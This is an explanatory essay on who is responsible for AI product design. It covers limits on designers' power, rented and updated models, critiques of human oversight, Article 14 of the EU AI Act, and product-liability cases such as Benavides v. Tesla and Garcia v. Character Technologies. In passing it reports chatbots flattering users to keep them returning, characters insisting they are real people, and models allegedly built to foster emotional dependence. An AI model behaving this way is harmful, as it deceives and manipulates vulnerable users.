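A month's notice of a new model helps the pharmacy only if someone there can refuse to switch to a version that fails the audit. The argument for shared responsibility assumes that a product team chooses how to present a system and can find out how its choices affect users. The team is therefore less responsible when managers overrule it, when the upstream developer withholds information or changes the model, or when the people who are supposed to catch errors are unable to.

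### Who can stop a release

For *Designing Responsible AI* (2023), Wang, Madaio and colleagues interviewed 15 user-experience practitioners and eight responsible-AI specialists at a large technology company in the summer of 2022. The specialists reviewed projects for possible harms, and some could block a release. The user-experience practitioners worked on the products every day but had less influence over their direction. One described telling teams what could go wrong for users and the business, then leaving them to decide whether to act. Even the specialists mostly advised teams that had asked for help, and both groups often joined a project after others had made decisions that were hard to reverse.

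The company's culture rewarded people for moving fast and emphasising the benefits of AI. Practitioners therefore tried not to look like "blockers", and much of their persuasion was extra work that the organisation didn't always recognise as part of the job. The persuasion sometimes worked. After one team ignored warnings about an idea, a practitioner on the team wrote fake newspaper headlines about how it could go wrong, and the team backed off.

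Richmond Wong (2020), in *Values by Design Imaginaries*, calls such methods "soft resistance". He interviewed 12 user-experience professionals who already saw social values as part of their work, and attended 12 industry meetups. His interviewees tried to change their companies' priorities from within while appearing to work as usual. In *Tactics of Soft Resistance in User Experience Professionals' Values Work* (2021), he adds that these tactics often rely on the technology industry's own logic, for example by making a business case for protecting users. A business case works best when what harms users also harms the company. A designer who wanted a less sycophantic chatbot might have to argue for a change that could reduce usage, since flattery made people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments more inclined to return.

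Engineers usually have higher status than designers in large technology companies, but many report similar limits. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21 about their ethical concerns. Even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't resolve these concerns, partly because of company incentives and their insecure positions.

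How a company divides design work can also weaken designers. *From the "Vacuum Chamber"*, a thesis based on 18 interviews and three months of observation at a large Chinese e-commerce company, describes how splitting design into specialised tasks undermined designers' control over the whole user experience. If one designer at the pharmacy draws the answer screen and another draws the page of sources, neither can ensure that customers notice an old leaflet. *Identifying the Barriers to Human-Centered Design in the Workplace* (2024), a study of 14 American professionals, recommends that designers combine their small acts of resistance into a strategy, but acknowledges that larger changes may have to come from above.

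These studies show how designers lose arguments, but not how often, because none of them counted the objections designers raised or recorded what became of them. The participants described their own experiences, and several of the studies deliberately recruited people already interested in ethics. Wang and colleagues all worked for the company they studied, and they did their interviews before ChatGPT's release. Still, if people unusually committed to preventing harm had little power over releases, less committed colleagues in the same jobs probably had no more.

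A designer who lacks the power to stop a release can't have a duty to stop it. That duty therefore stays with the company, which decides who has the power and can change that decision. For example, after the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI promised that testers' misgivings could block future releases. The pharmacy could likewise authorize the pharmacist who runs its audit to reject a new version.

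### When people answer only for their own component

Many engineers build AI products from ready-made parts. Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 of them for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023). According to the summary of their findings in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), this way of working can lead people to take responsibility only for the components they directly control and to ignore harms elsewhere. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes a version of the problem of many hands within single organisations. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another part of the chain.

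The engineers are partly right, since nobody can repair a component they have no access to. But people also control how their own part affects the others. Suppose an engineer at the pharmacy writes software that retrieves the right passage from a leaflet but drops the leaflet's date. The software works as specified, but the designer has no date to display. The engineer isn't responsible for the screen, but could have asked what the designer needed. People with limited control are not responsible for repairing other components, but they are still responsible for finding out whether their own work makes failures elsewhere harder to notice.

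### What a team cannot find out about a rented model

*Designerly Understanding* (Liao, Subramonyam and colleagues, 2023) explains that designers find language models difficult to work with, which limits their ability to decide whether, where and how to use AI. Engineers also have trouble, according to interviews with 21 professionals at 14 organisations described by Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. The engineers found that they could no longer build software to exact specifications, and they often considered the training data someone else's responsibility.

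A team that doesn't understand how a model works has to check a confidence figure by reviewing answers, which takes time. Suppose the pharmacy wants to label some answers "90% sure". The label is accurate only if about 90% of those answers are right. To check this to within three percentage points at the usual 95% confidence level, pharmacists would have to review about 0.9 × 0.1 × (1.96 ÷ 0.03)² = 384 answers, which would take almost 13 hours at two minutes each.

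Even then, the figure would be an average. If enough customers asked about opening hours, the label could pass this check even if the chatbot were right about opening hours 98% of the time and about drug interactions only 70% of the time. Testing the label separately for ten topics would take 3,840 answers and 128 hours, and the pharmacy would have to repeat the work whenever the model changed. The team also needs a signal from the model to decide which answers get the label, and the developer may not provide a useful one. A team that can't do all this shouldn't display a percentage.

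Tests can also miss rare mistakes. If pharmacists check 1,000 randomly chosen answers and find no dangerous mistake, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, since a system with that rate would produce a clean sample about one time in 20. At 10,000 answers a day, that would mean about 30 dangerous answers daily.

A team can't sample real use before release. Practitioners told Wang and colleagues that short, supervised sessions with invented examples miss problems that arise when people bring their own data and needs. One who worked on a health product said someone with an actual medical condition may be much more anxious than a study participant. This difference matters for accuracy as well as comfort. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that models trained to be warm made more errors when users said they were sad, and a test made up of calm, neatly worded questions would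 have missed that increase.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why an organisation using AI may not know about risks its suppliers created. The suppliers may keep the information confidential, may not know about the risk themselves, or the risk may appear only when their components work together. For example, a developer might train a model to give short answers, and a drug company might put an important warning in the last sentence of its leaflet. Each choice is reasonable, but together they could produce answers that omit the warning.

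The team therefore has no duty to foresee every failure. But it knows which subjects and kinds of user it hasn't tested, and it can keep the chatbot away from those subjects or tell customers about the gaps in testing.

### When the developer changes the model

A product can change without its team doing anything. The pharmacy's software sends each question, along with the name of a model, to the developer's computers. If that name refers to whichever version is current, the developer can replace the model overnight.

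Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou documented an early case in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They gave the same programming problems to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of answers that worked without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. The model hadn't necessarily become worse at programming, but a product that ran its answers directly would have failed far more often.

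Teams can often avoid such surprises by version pinning, which means requesting one dated version of a model by name. The product then keeps the version that the team tested, along with its known faults, until the developer retires it. However, the developer can still change the filters or other software around the model. A team that downloads an open-weight model can keep it indefinitely, but then has to run and secure it.

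When a provider retires a pinned version, the team has to retest the product and check which questions the new version gets wrong. Two versions with the same error rate can make different errors. Suppose pharmacists put the same 1,000 questions to both versions and each gets 20 wrong. If both miss only eight of the same questions, the new version has corrected 12 errors and introduced 12 others. The team designed its warnings around the old errors, so customers may now see warnings beside good answers and none beside the new mistakes. Checking the new version's 1,000 answers takes about 33 hours, and the team then needs more time to rewrite and test the warnings.

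A contract can secure that time by requiring notice before a version is retired and a period in which both versions are available. It could also require a description of what has changed and prompt reports of serious errors that other customers have found. But a small pharmacy chain may have to accept the developer's standard terms, and no contract guarantees that the next version will be good enough. If it isn't, the pharmacy can change suppliers, restrict the chatbot or shut it down. One specialist told Wang and colleagues that blocking a list of outputs was the only practical remedy for some products because the product team couldn't retrain the model, though another compared suppressing results this way to using a sledgehammer.

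*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, while leaving primary responsibility with the regulated organisation that uses the system. By these criteria, a developer that changes a model without notice bears much of the responsibility for the resulting errors. If the developer gives a month's notice and a pharmacy using the model does no tests, more of the responsibility falls on the pharmacy. To apply these criteria after an accident, investigators need to know which version of the model produced the answer, and *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* warns that poor records across the supply chain make this hard to trace.

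### Green's case against human oversight

Many rules deal with a system's errors by requiring a person to check its decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. They included 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about tools that predict risk in American criminal justice and child welfare. He found three approaches to human oversight and argues that none offers reliable protection.

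| What the documents require or emphasise | Number | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| No decisions made "solely" by a machine | 20 | Someone who approves everything can satisfy the rule |
| Human discretion | 14 | People often override the system in the wrong cases |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | The proposed conditions don't improve decisions or are very hard to meet |

Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment a system produces a particular decision. In one of his examples, London police officers checked matches from a facial recognition system and judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. In another, American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

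The documents that call for meaningful input suggest that reviewers should understand the system and consider other information. But Green cites studies in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations, and others in which people still deferred to automated systems after training and explicit instructions to verify them. He traces these problems to organisations adopting a system because it predicts better than their staff, then asking the same staff to spot its mistakes.

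This mismatch can make results worse. In Irons and colleagues' experiment on checking extracted details, people who had the full article caught about 74% of the wrong answers and rejected about 9% of the right ones. If every rejection replaces a wrong answer with a right one, or a right one with a wrong one, these reviewers would correct 222 of 1,000 answers and spoil 63 when the system is wrong 30% of the time. When it is wrong only 5% of the time, they would correct 37 and spoil about 86. At these rates, checking increases the number of right answers only when the system's error rate is above 0.09 ÷ (0.74 + 0.09), or about 11%. Reviewers may still be worth having for a more accurate system if missing an error does much more harm than spoiling a right answer, or if a second person looks at whatever they reject.

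Green's other objection is that oversight policies make faulty tools seem acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion in sentencing. The court upheld one man's sentence because the lower court would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a tool can improve decisions only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that isn't allowed to change any.

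Oversight policies also shift blame onto frontline staff. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match, the companies that made the system blamed its operators, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put such a tool into use.

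### Institutional oversight

Green would require agencies to explain in writing, before using an algorithm, why it suits a particular decision. He would ban some uses outright, including facial recognition by the police. For other uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how much individual judgment the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A well-tested algorithm could make most decisions that follow fixed rules, but an untrustworthy one would have no part in decisions that require individual judgment. In mixed cases, people would decide alone unless research showed that the algorithm helped them.

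The agency would also need evidence that people can oversee the algorithm. It would start with laboratory experiments on members of the public, repeat them with the professionals who would use the tool, and continue monitoring after adoption. The public or an elected body would then review the agency's report and decide whether to approve it. Green models this review on the one in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

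Green proposes this process without testing it, so nobody knows whether it would work better. A city council might lack the expertise to question an agency's report, or might approve whatever it receives, and its approval could then make a faulty tool look acceptable. Private companies have no council to answer to, but they can still adopt the rule that a human check doesn't count as a safeguard until someone has shown that it works. Under that rule, an agent's approval prompts would not count if users refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did.

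Institutional oversight overlaps with the monitoring that a product team can do. Green's criticism applies to a customer or caseworker who has to judge each output alone, but a team that audits a random sample doesn't rely on that person to catch every error. If Green is right, the team has more reason to check outputs itself instead of leaving that to users.

### When oversight can work

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue that people can oversee AI systems under four conditions. The overseer needs enough power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. A product team can do much to provide the first two, with a working stop button and evidence a reviewer has time to read. The employer largely controls the other two. A caseworker with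 80 files to finish by five o'clock may be too tired to concentrate, and one whose manager questions every disagreement with the system has a reason to agree with it.

Johann Laux, who studies human oversight at the University of Oxford, wants evidence that such conditions are enough in practice. On an Oxford Internet Institute podcast in February 2026, he said that a company can satisfy a checklist by giving an overseer two pages of instructions, but it has to test the person afterwards to learn whether the instructions work. He acknowledged that such tests are slow and expensive. He also expects that people overseeing fast-moving software agents will need AI tools to alert them to problems. Somebody would then have to measure how many problems those tools miss.

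Laux gave an example of how a clear rule can fail without authority behind it. A developer tells an employer that women's selection rate should be at least 80% of men's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women, which makes the women's rate 75% of the men's. The overseer might decide that three against four is fair enough, or report the problem to a supervisor who thinks so, and the interface can't make either of them act on the correct number it supplied.

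Green partly agrees with these researchers. He calls the potential of better oversight an open question and cites Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs as promising. He also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. But he doubts that training and design can fully solve the problem, and he would presume that oversight fails until someone proves otherwise.

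Experiments on interfaces support that presumption, but they don't show that people are incapable of oversight. In Irons and colleagues' study, people accepted about three times as many wrong answers with an AI explanation as with retrieved paragraphs. Such a large difference suggests that design matters a great deal and that a team can't know how well its users check answers without measuring it. A team can't have a duty to guarantee that users will catch errors, but it can have a duty to test whether they do and to provide another safeguard if they don't.

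### Whether good interfaces legitimise bad systems

Green argues that even perfect oversight could do harm, because some systems would be unjust even if they made no errors. Police could use an accurate facial recognition system to expand surveillance. Effective checking would remove the objection that the system makes mistakes, making it harder to argue that the police shouldn't use it at all. Designers who build a clear interface for a welfare-fraud detector might face the same criticism, because the interface would help the welfare office defend the detector as well as help caseworkers catch false accusations.

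According to Laux, studies find that people tend to trust an AI system more when they learn that there is a human in the loop, and this trust is misplaced if the human can't oversee the system effectively. Telling users that "a caseworker reviews every decision" can therefore lead them to trust the system more than they should.

Designers can't avoid the problem by leaving the interface bad, since more people would then face false accusations while the argument about the detector continued. The objection that a better interface helps justify the system would also apply to almost any safety improvement to a product that somebody opposes. It is most convincing when an organisation cites the interface as its reason for adopting a system. Designers can make that harder by reporting what the interface doesn't fix. If caseworkers in a test caught 40 of 100 false accusations, the report should say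 that they missed 60. It should also say that the test didn't examine whether the office ought to score claimants at all, a decision that belongs to people who answer to the public.

### People who never see the interface

Better interfaces also do little for people who never use them. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, observes that research on human oversight usually centres on the professional who operates the system. Researchers may examine whether a judge or caseworker exercises sound judgment, for example. Ji also asks whether the person subject to the decision can understand, question and reshape it.

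Suppose a caseworker reviews a refusal of housing benefit. The screen shows an income of €1,900 a month, which matches the tax record and every other document in the file. Only the applicant knows that she lost her job in March. The caseworker could check everything on the screen and still approve the wrong decision, and rearranging the screen would not help. The welfare office would have to ask the applicant about her income before deciding, or give her a workable way to appeal.

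The product team may never hear about the applicant, since it learns about its product mainly from caseworkers' comments, usability tests and logs. If the office is the customer and won't let the team contact applicants, the team can't design for them properly. The team can still ask who will receive the decisions, propose a letter that states the income figure used, and tell the office that a test with caseworkers doesn't show whether applicants can correct mistakes.

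### The duties that remain

A team with little authority and no access to the model's internal workings can still test what its users see. It can put difficult questions to the product and measure how often people notice wrong answers. When time is short, it can start with the parts it knows least about. One of Wang and colleagues' interviewees, faced with 21 features, advised the team to look first at five that nobody seemed to have tested.

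The team can document what it did and did not test, and on which version of the model. It can also record who decided to release the product despite a known problem. These notes help colleagues who take over the product and make it harder for a company to blame a designer for someone else's decision.

Reporting matters because companies often don't share information with each other. The pharmacy may be the first to learn that a model confuses two medicines with similar names, and the developer can warn other customers only if someone tells it. Within the pharmacy, a designer has to escalate a serious problem to somebody who can act on it, with enough detail to show the danger. A manager can easily put off a report that "users may find the date confusing", but "twelve of 20 people missed the date, and four chose the wrong dose" gives the manager enough information to decide and leaves them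 answerable for the decision.

Designers have the most control over what users are told about the product. Suppose a manager wants to put "Checked by pharmacists" beside every answer, although pharmacists check only 500 of the 10,000 answers a day. The designer may have no budget to check the other 9,500, but can propose "Pharmacists check a sample of our answers every day" and decline to write the false version. Refusing can harm an employee in an insecure job more than it harms the company, so a written objection is probably enough when little is at stake, but not when a false assurance could kill someone.

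## Who the law holds responsible for interface design

If a false "Checked by pharmacists" label leads a customer to take the wrong dose, the customer will usually claim against the pharmacy rather than the designer who wrote the label. The pharmacy offered the product and is more likely to have insurance, and in most legal systems employers are liable for harm their employees cause at work. The designer's choices still matter legally, because courts and legislators increasingly treat a product's presentation, and the means of checking and stopping it, as part of its safety.

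### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on companies that supply "high-risk" systems. These include many systems used in hiring, education, policing and access to public services, as well as AI in products such as medical devices that need an outside safety assessment. The pharmacy's chatbot would probably not be high-risk unless it counted as such a device. A system that helps a welfare office decide who receives benefits would normally be high-risk.

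Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system or sells it under its own name, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page explicitly includes "appropriate human-machine interface tools". The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the organisation that uses it (the deployer), or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

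- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output too readily;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A product team can't meet these requirements with instructions alone. If a caseworker's screen has an "Approve" button but no way to record a different decision, the caseworker can't override the system. A stop button that leaves half of a claimant's records in one database and half in another doesn't produce a safe state. The safeguards must also cover misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, which could include caseworkers approving files without reading them at the end of a busy day.

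For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. However, EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities on the grounds that this requirement is disproportionate. The exemption could therefore cover officers like those in Green's examples, who accepted far too many false matches.

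These duties do not apply yet. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Until then, a provider that leaves out the stop button does not violate Article 14, though it may be breaking other laws.

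### A bias that arises in someone else's workplace

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 may be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They argue that it gives the main duty to the provider, which controls only some of the causes. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the bias occurs in the deployer's office, where it also depends on workload, training, tiredness and whether staff have to answer for their decisions.

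Article 26 of the Act separately requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could plausibly read it together with Article 14 and require deployers, too, to make overseers aware of the bias, as far as deployers control its causes. That reading would better match each party's duties to what it controls, but no court has to adopt it.

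Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will meet their duty to enable awareness of automation bias, under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, merely by giving notice. A provider could add "Beware of automation bias" to the screen and claim to have complied. They argue that this would not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a provider has to find out whether its measures work. The wording leaves room for disagreement, since it refers to enabling awareness and not to reducing the bias itself.

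A provider anxious to comply might also fill the screen with doubts about every output, and reviewers might then reject many correct ones. Those mistakes would harm the deployer and the people whose cases the reviewers decide, while the provider could show that it had warned against overreliance. Article 14 does not mention any opposite bias, such as the tendency to distrust algorithms even when they are more accurate than people.

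Even a clear duty would be hard to enforce. Suppose a careful reviewer misses 20% of a system's wrong outputs. A single miss by a caseworker would then prove almost nothing. If the caseworker misses 8 out of 20, chance is a poor explanation, since a careful reviewer would miss 8 or more only about 3% of the time. But the cause could still be poor information or tiredness. Someone would also first have to establish which outputs were wrong, and people may not agree on that when the decisions are about fairness.

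Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of oversight, for example by checking the times of decisions for signs of inattention. If a log shows that a caseworker approved 40 complicated files in ten minutes, an expert could treat that as a sign of inattention without knowing what the caseworker was thinking. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the required measures can change as the evidence does. The most demanding option would be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they doubt that legislators would require such expensive testing for every high-risk system.

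The rules for deciding which systems count as high-risk have a further weakness. A provider can itself conclude that a system in a listed field poses no significant risk, for instance because the system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. But automation bias can give even a supportive system a large influence. The provider would then be exempt from the duty to counter that bias because it had assumed the bias wouldn't matter.

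Complying with Article 14 also doesn't exempt organisations from the EU's older data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender draws heavily on the score. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision may still count as automated even when the credit agency and the lender have both complied with the AI Act and a trained person has given final approval.

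### When an interface makes a product defective

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for compensating people harmed by defective products, even if nobody was careless, and explicitly counts software as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Some summaries, including Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), give 9 December, which was the date in the directive before a correction published in May.

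A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's presentation, labelling, design and instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use, and the specific needs of its intended users. In the pharmacy's case, a court could consider that the chatbot hid the leaflet's date behind a click, that customers rarely click, and that many of them are ill or worried. The evidence on trust cues would matter because it helps establish which uses a company could have foreseen.

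A court can't treat an old screen as defective merely because a later one is better. This protects teams from being penalised for learning from mistakes. If the pharmacy moves the date beside the answer after an accident, the claimant would still have to show that the old screen fell below the safety people could expect.

The pharmacy also can't avoid liability through its terms of service, since the directive doesn't allow contracts to limit an injured person's claim. A disclaimer such as "We accept no responsibility for wrong answers" would have no effect on such a claim. A specific warning might matter, however, because it changes the product's presentation and perhaps what customers can reasonably expect. If a customer read "ask the pharmacist before combining these medicines" and combined them without asking, a court could reduce or refuse compensation because of the customer's own fault.

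The largest uncertainty for chatbots may be the distinction between software and information. Legal 500 explains that media content and e-books don't count as products under the directive. If the pharmacy's software retrieves the wrong leaflet or drops its date, the defect is fairly clearly in the software. If the software works as designed but the leaflet contains a false statement, the pharmacy could argue that the false information isn't a defect in the product. Courts may find this line hard to draw for a language model, because it generates the text as it runs.

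The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. Only natural persons can claim, and Legal 500 notes that they can't claim for purely financial loss. If a bank's faulty system wrongly refused someone a loan, that person would need another legal basis for a claim, even if the loan officer had seen a misleading screen.

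### Proving a defect in an opaque system

Claimants normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but when a system is opaque, the company holds most of the evidence. Stewart's review of legal cases found that people who challenged algorithmic decisions without evidence nearly always lost. The European Union responded with disclosure rules and with presumptions in the claimant's favor, which the company can rebut.

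In a claim against the pharmacy, these rules could work as follows:

1. The customer presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as a screenshot of the answer and a doctor's report.
2. At the customer's request, the court orders the pharmacy to disclose relevant evidence, perhaps the logs, the version of the leaflet and the results of tests with users. It can protect trade secrets.
3. If the pharmacy fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective.
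4. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the harm if this kind of harm is typical of the defect. An overdose would be typical of a chatbot that displays outdated doses.
5. The pharmacy can try to rebut each presumption, for example by showing that the customer had followed a printed leaflet with the same dose.

Courts must also presume a defect, a causal link, or both if the claimant shows that what they are trying to prove is likely, but technical complexity makes full proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. They must presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use or breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of harm that occurred. Once Article 14 applies, a patient might therefore argue that a high-risk medical system should be presumed defective because it lacks an override.

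The disclosure rules make a team's records more important, but they may also discourage a company from making any. A report that "twelve of 20 people missed the date" could help a customer prove that the pharmacy knew of the danger. A company that ran no tests would have less to disclose, but it would also have less evidence to rebut a presumption. Ignorance alone would not excuse it, because a manufacturer escapes liability for an undiscovered defect only if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. For instance, a team that never read the published research on warm chatbots couldn't claim that nobody knew warmth might reduce accuracy.

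### Updates and rented models

Manufacturers of ordinary goods can often defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. Under the directive, they can't use that defence if the defect comes from software, a software update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as these were within their control. A successful test in January therefore wouldn't protect the pharmacy from liability for a defect that a bad update introduced in June. This part of the law is the closest to the moral argument that a team remains responsible for its product while it still invites customers to rely on it.

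"Control" includes authorising or consenting to another company's updates. The pharmacy has arguably consented to changes it hasn't tested if it requests whichever version of a model is current. Pinning a version would at least let it decide when to switch.

The pharmacy can be the manufacturer of its chatbot even though it didn't train the model. A manufacturer includes anyone who has a product designed and anyone who presents themselves as its maker by putting their name on it. The manufacturer is also liable for defective components it integrated into the product. The upstream developer can also be liable if its model was defective and made the chatbot defective. The developer has a defence if the fault lay in the pharmacy's design, such as a fixed instruction to keep every answer to one sentence, which cut off the warnings.

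If the pharmacy and the developer are both liable, the customer can claim the whole amount from either one. If the harm comes to €60,000, the pharmacy may have to pay all of it and then recover a share from the developer under national law. The companies can decide by contract who finally bears the cost, but not how much the customer receives. If the pharmacy agreed to waive its right to recover from a small software company, it has to bear that company's share itself.

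The United Kingdom's product liability law dates from 1987, and how it treats software is uncertain. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, opened a consultation on 8 October 2026. Its *Product liability* page sets out provisional proposals to extend the definition of a product to software, AI systems, and the "design components and features" of social media and other online platforms. This wording would cover interface design more directly than the EU's definition does. The proposals also include a presumption of defect where proof is exceptionally difficult. The consultation closes in January 2027, and the final report is due late that year. The government would then decide whether to legislate.

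### Design defects and failure to warn in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, so the rules vary. Under one common rule, a product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the company's failure to use it left the product unreasonably dangerous. Courts in some states instead ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. A failure to warn means the company didn't give adequate instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk.

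A customer could bring both kinds of claim over the pharmacy's hidden date, arguing that displaying it would have been a cheap and safer design, and that the pharmacy should have warned people about old leaflets. A warning wouldn't necessarily defeat the design claim, because a company may have to remove a danger from its design if it reasonably can.

A federal jury in Miami considered both kinds of claim in Benavides v. Tesla. In 2019, a driver using Autopilot reached for his dropped phone, and his car ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida. It killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside a parked car. The family's lawyers argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had overstated what it could do. Tesla blamed the driver, who had been pressing the accelerator. In August 2025 the jury found the driver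 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. The company said it would appeal.

The verdict shows that a jury can hold a manufacturer partly responsible even when the driver was plainly careless. It doesn't establish how much the name "Autopilot" contributed, because the jury considered the system's design and Tesla's warnings together. Under the EU directive, by contrast, a third party's conduct doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes an injured person. If a court had found the car defective, the victims could have claimed their full compensation from Tesla, which could then have tried to recover the driver's share from him.

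### What the court decided in Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that made the app, its two founders, and Google. Many of her allegations concerned the interface. According to the 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (US District Court, Middle District of Florida), she alleged that the characters imitated stuttering, displayed dots as if someone were typing, and often insisted that they were real people. She alleged that these human-like features were a defect and had led her son to read too much meaning into the characters' words.

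The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, and Judge Anne Conway largely refused in May 2025. A judge deciding such a request assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and considers whether they could support a legal claim. Conway therefore decided what Garcia could try to prove, without deciding what had happened.

| Question | What the order decided |
|---|---|
| Is the app a product? | Yes, for claims about defects in the app itself |
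| Are the characters' replies protected speech? | The court was not prepared to hold that they are "at this stage" |
| Can Google be liable? | Garcia had alleged enough for her claims to proceed |
| Can the Florida court hear the case against the founders? | Left open until the parties had gathered evidence on the point |
| Did the app's design cause the death? | Not considered |

The judge had so far only declined to accept the defendants' argument that the chatbot's outputs are protected speech. They had compared the characters with video games and social media, which have constitutional protection, but hadn't explained why words produced by a language model are speech. She had also decided only that the allegations against Google, if true, could make it liable as the maker of a component and for assisting Character Technologies. Some reports made the order sound more final. Mealey's *Judge*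 (2025), a legal news report, stated that the chatbot was a product, that its outputs weren't protected speech and that Google's involvement made it liable.

The ruling on whether the app was a product was also limited. Character Technologies had argued that software can't be a product because it isn't a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The judge accepted the app as a product only where a claim arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. *Is an AI chatbot a product*, by the law firm Winston & Strawn, describes the same limit.

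Under this distinction, the typing dots are easier to challenge than an opinion a character expresses. Many features fall between the two. A character's claim to be a real person, for example, is part of its dialogue, but a company can also test for such claims and train or instruct its model not to make them. The order allowed Garcia to argue that such choices were design defects, but it did not settle how to classify every feature.

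No court will now decide these questions in Garcia's case unless someone reopens it. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle her case and four similar ones in other states, according to The Daily Record's *Google and chatbot start-up Character move to settle teen suicide lawsuits* (2026), and Judge Conway dismissed Garcia's case. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the parties had 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. ABC17 News reported that the settlement included the founders and that its terms weren't available. Companies settle for many reasons, and a settlement doesn't establish that the design was defective. The legal scholar Eric Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins of this kind might give plaintiffs false hope.

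In a similar case, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California in August 2025. They allege that the company designed GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, to encourage emotional dependence through features such as memory and a human-like, agreeable manner, and failed to warn users of the danger. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. Researchers have tested these kinds of features in experiments, but an average effect on trust or reliance can't show what caused one person's death. A court would need evidence about the product Adam used, his conversations and his circumstances.

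### When clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation

In American health care, an interface can help determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a piece of software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals isn't a medical device if it lets them independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, for example. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on how it applies these conditions.

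Suppose the pharmacy builds a tool that warns its pharmacists about drug interactions. The tool would give them something to review if it displayed the relevant passage, its date and the patient's current medicines, but not if it showed only "High risk: 87%". This exemption covers only software for professionals, so it doesn't apply to the pharmacy's chatbot for customers.

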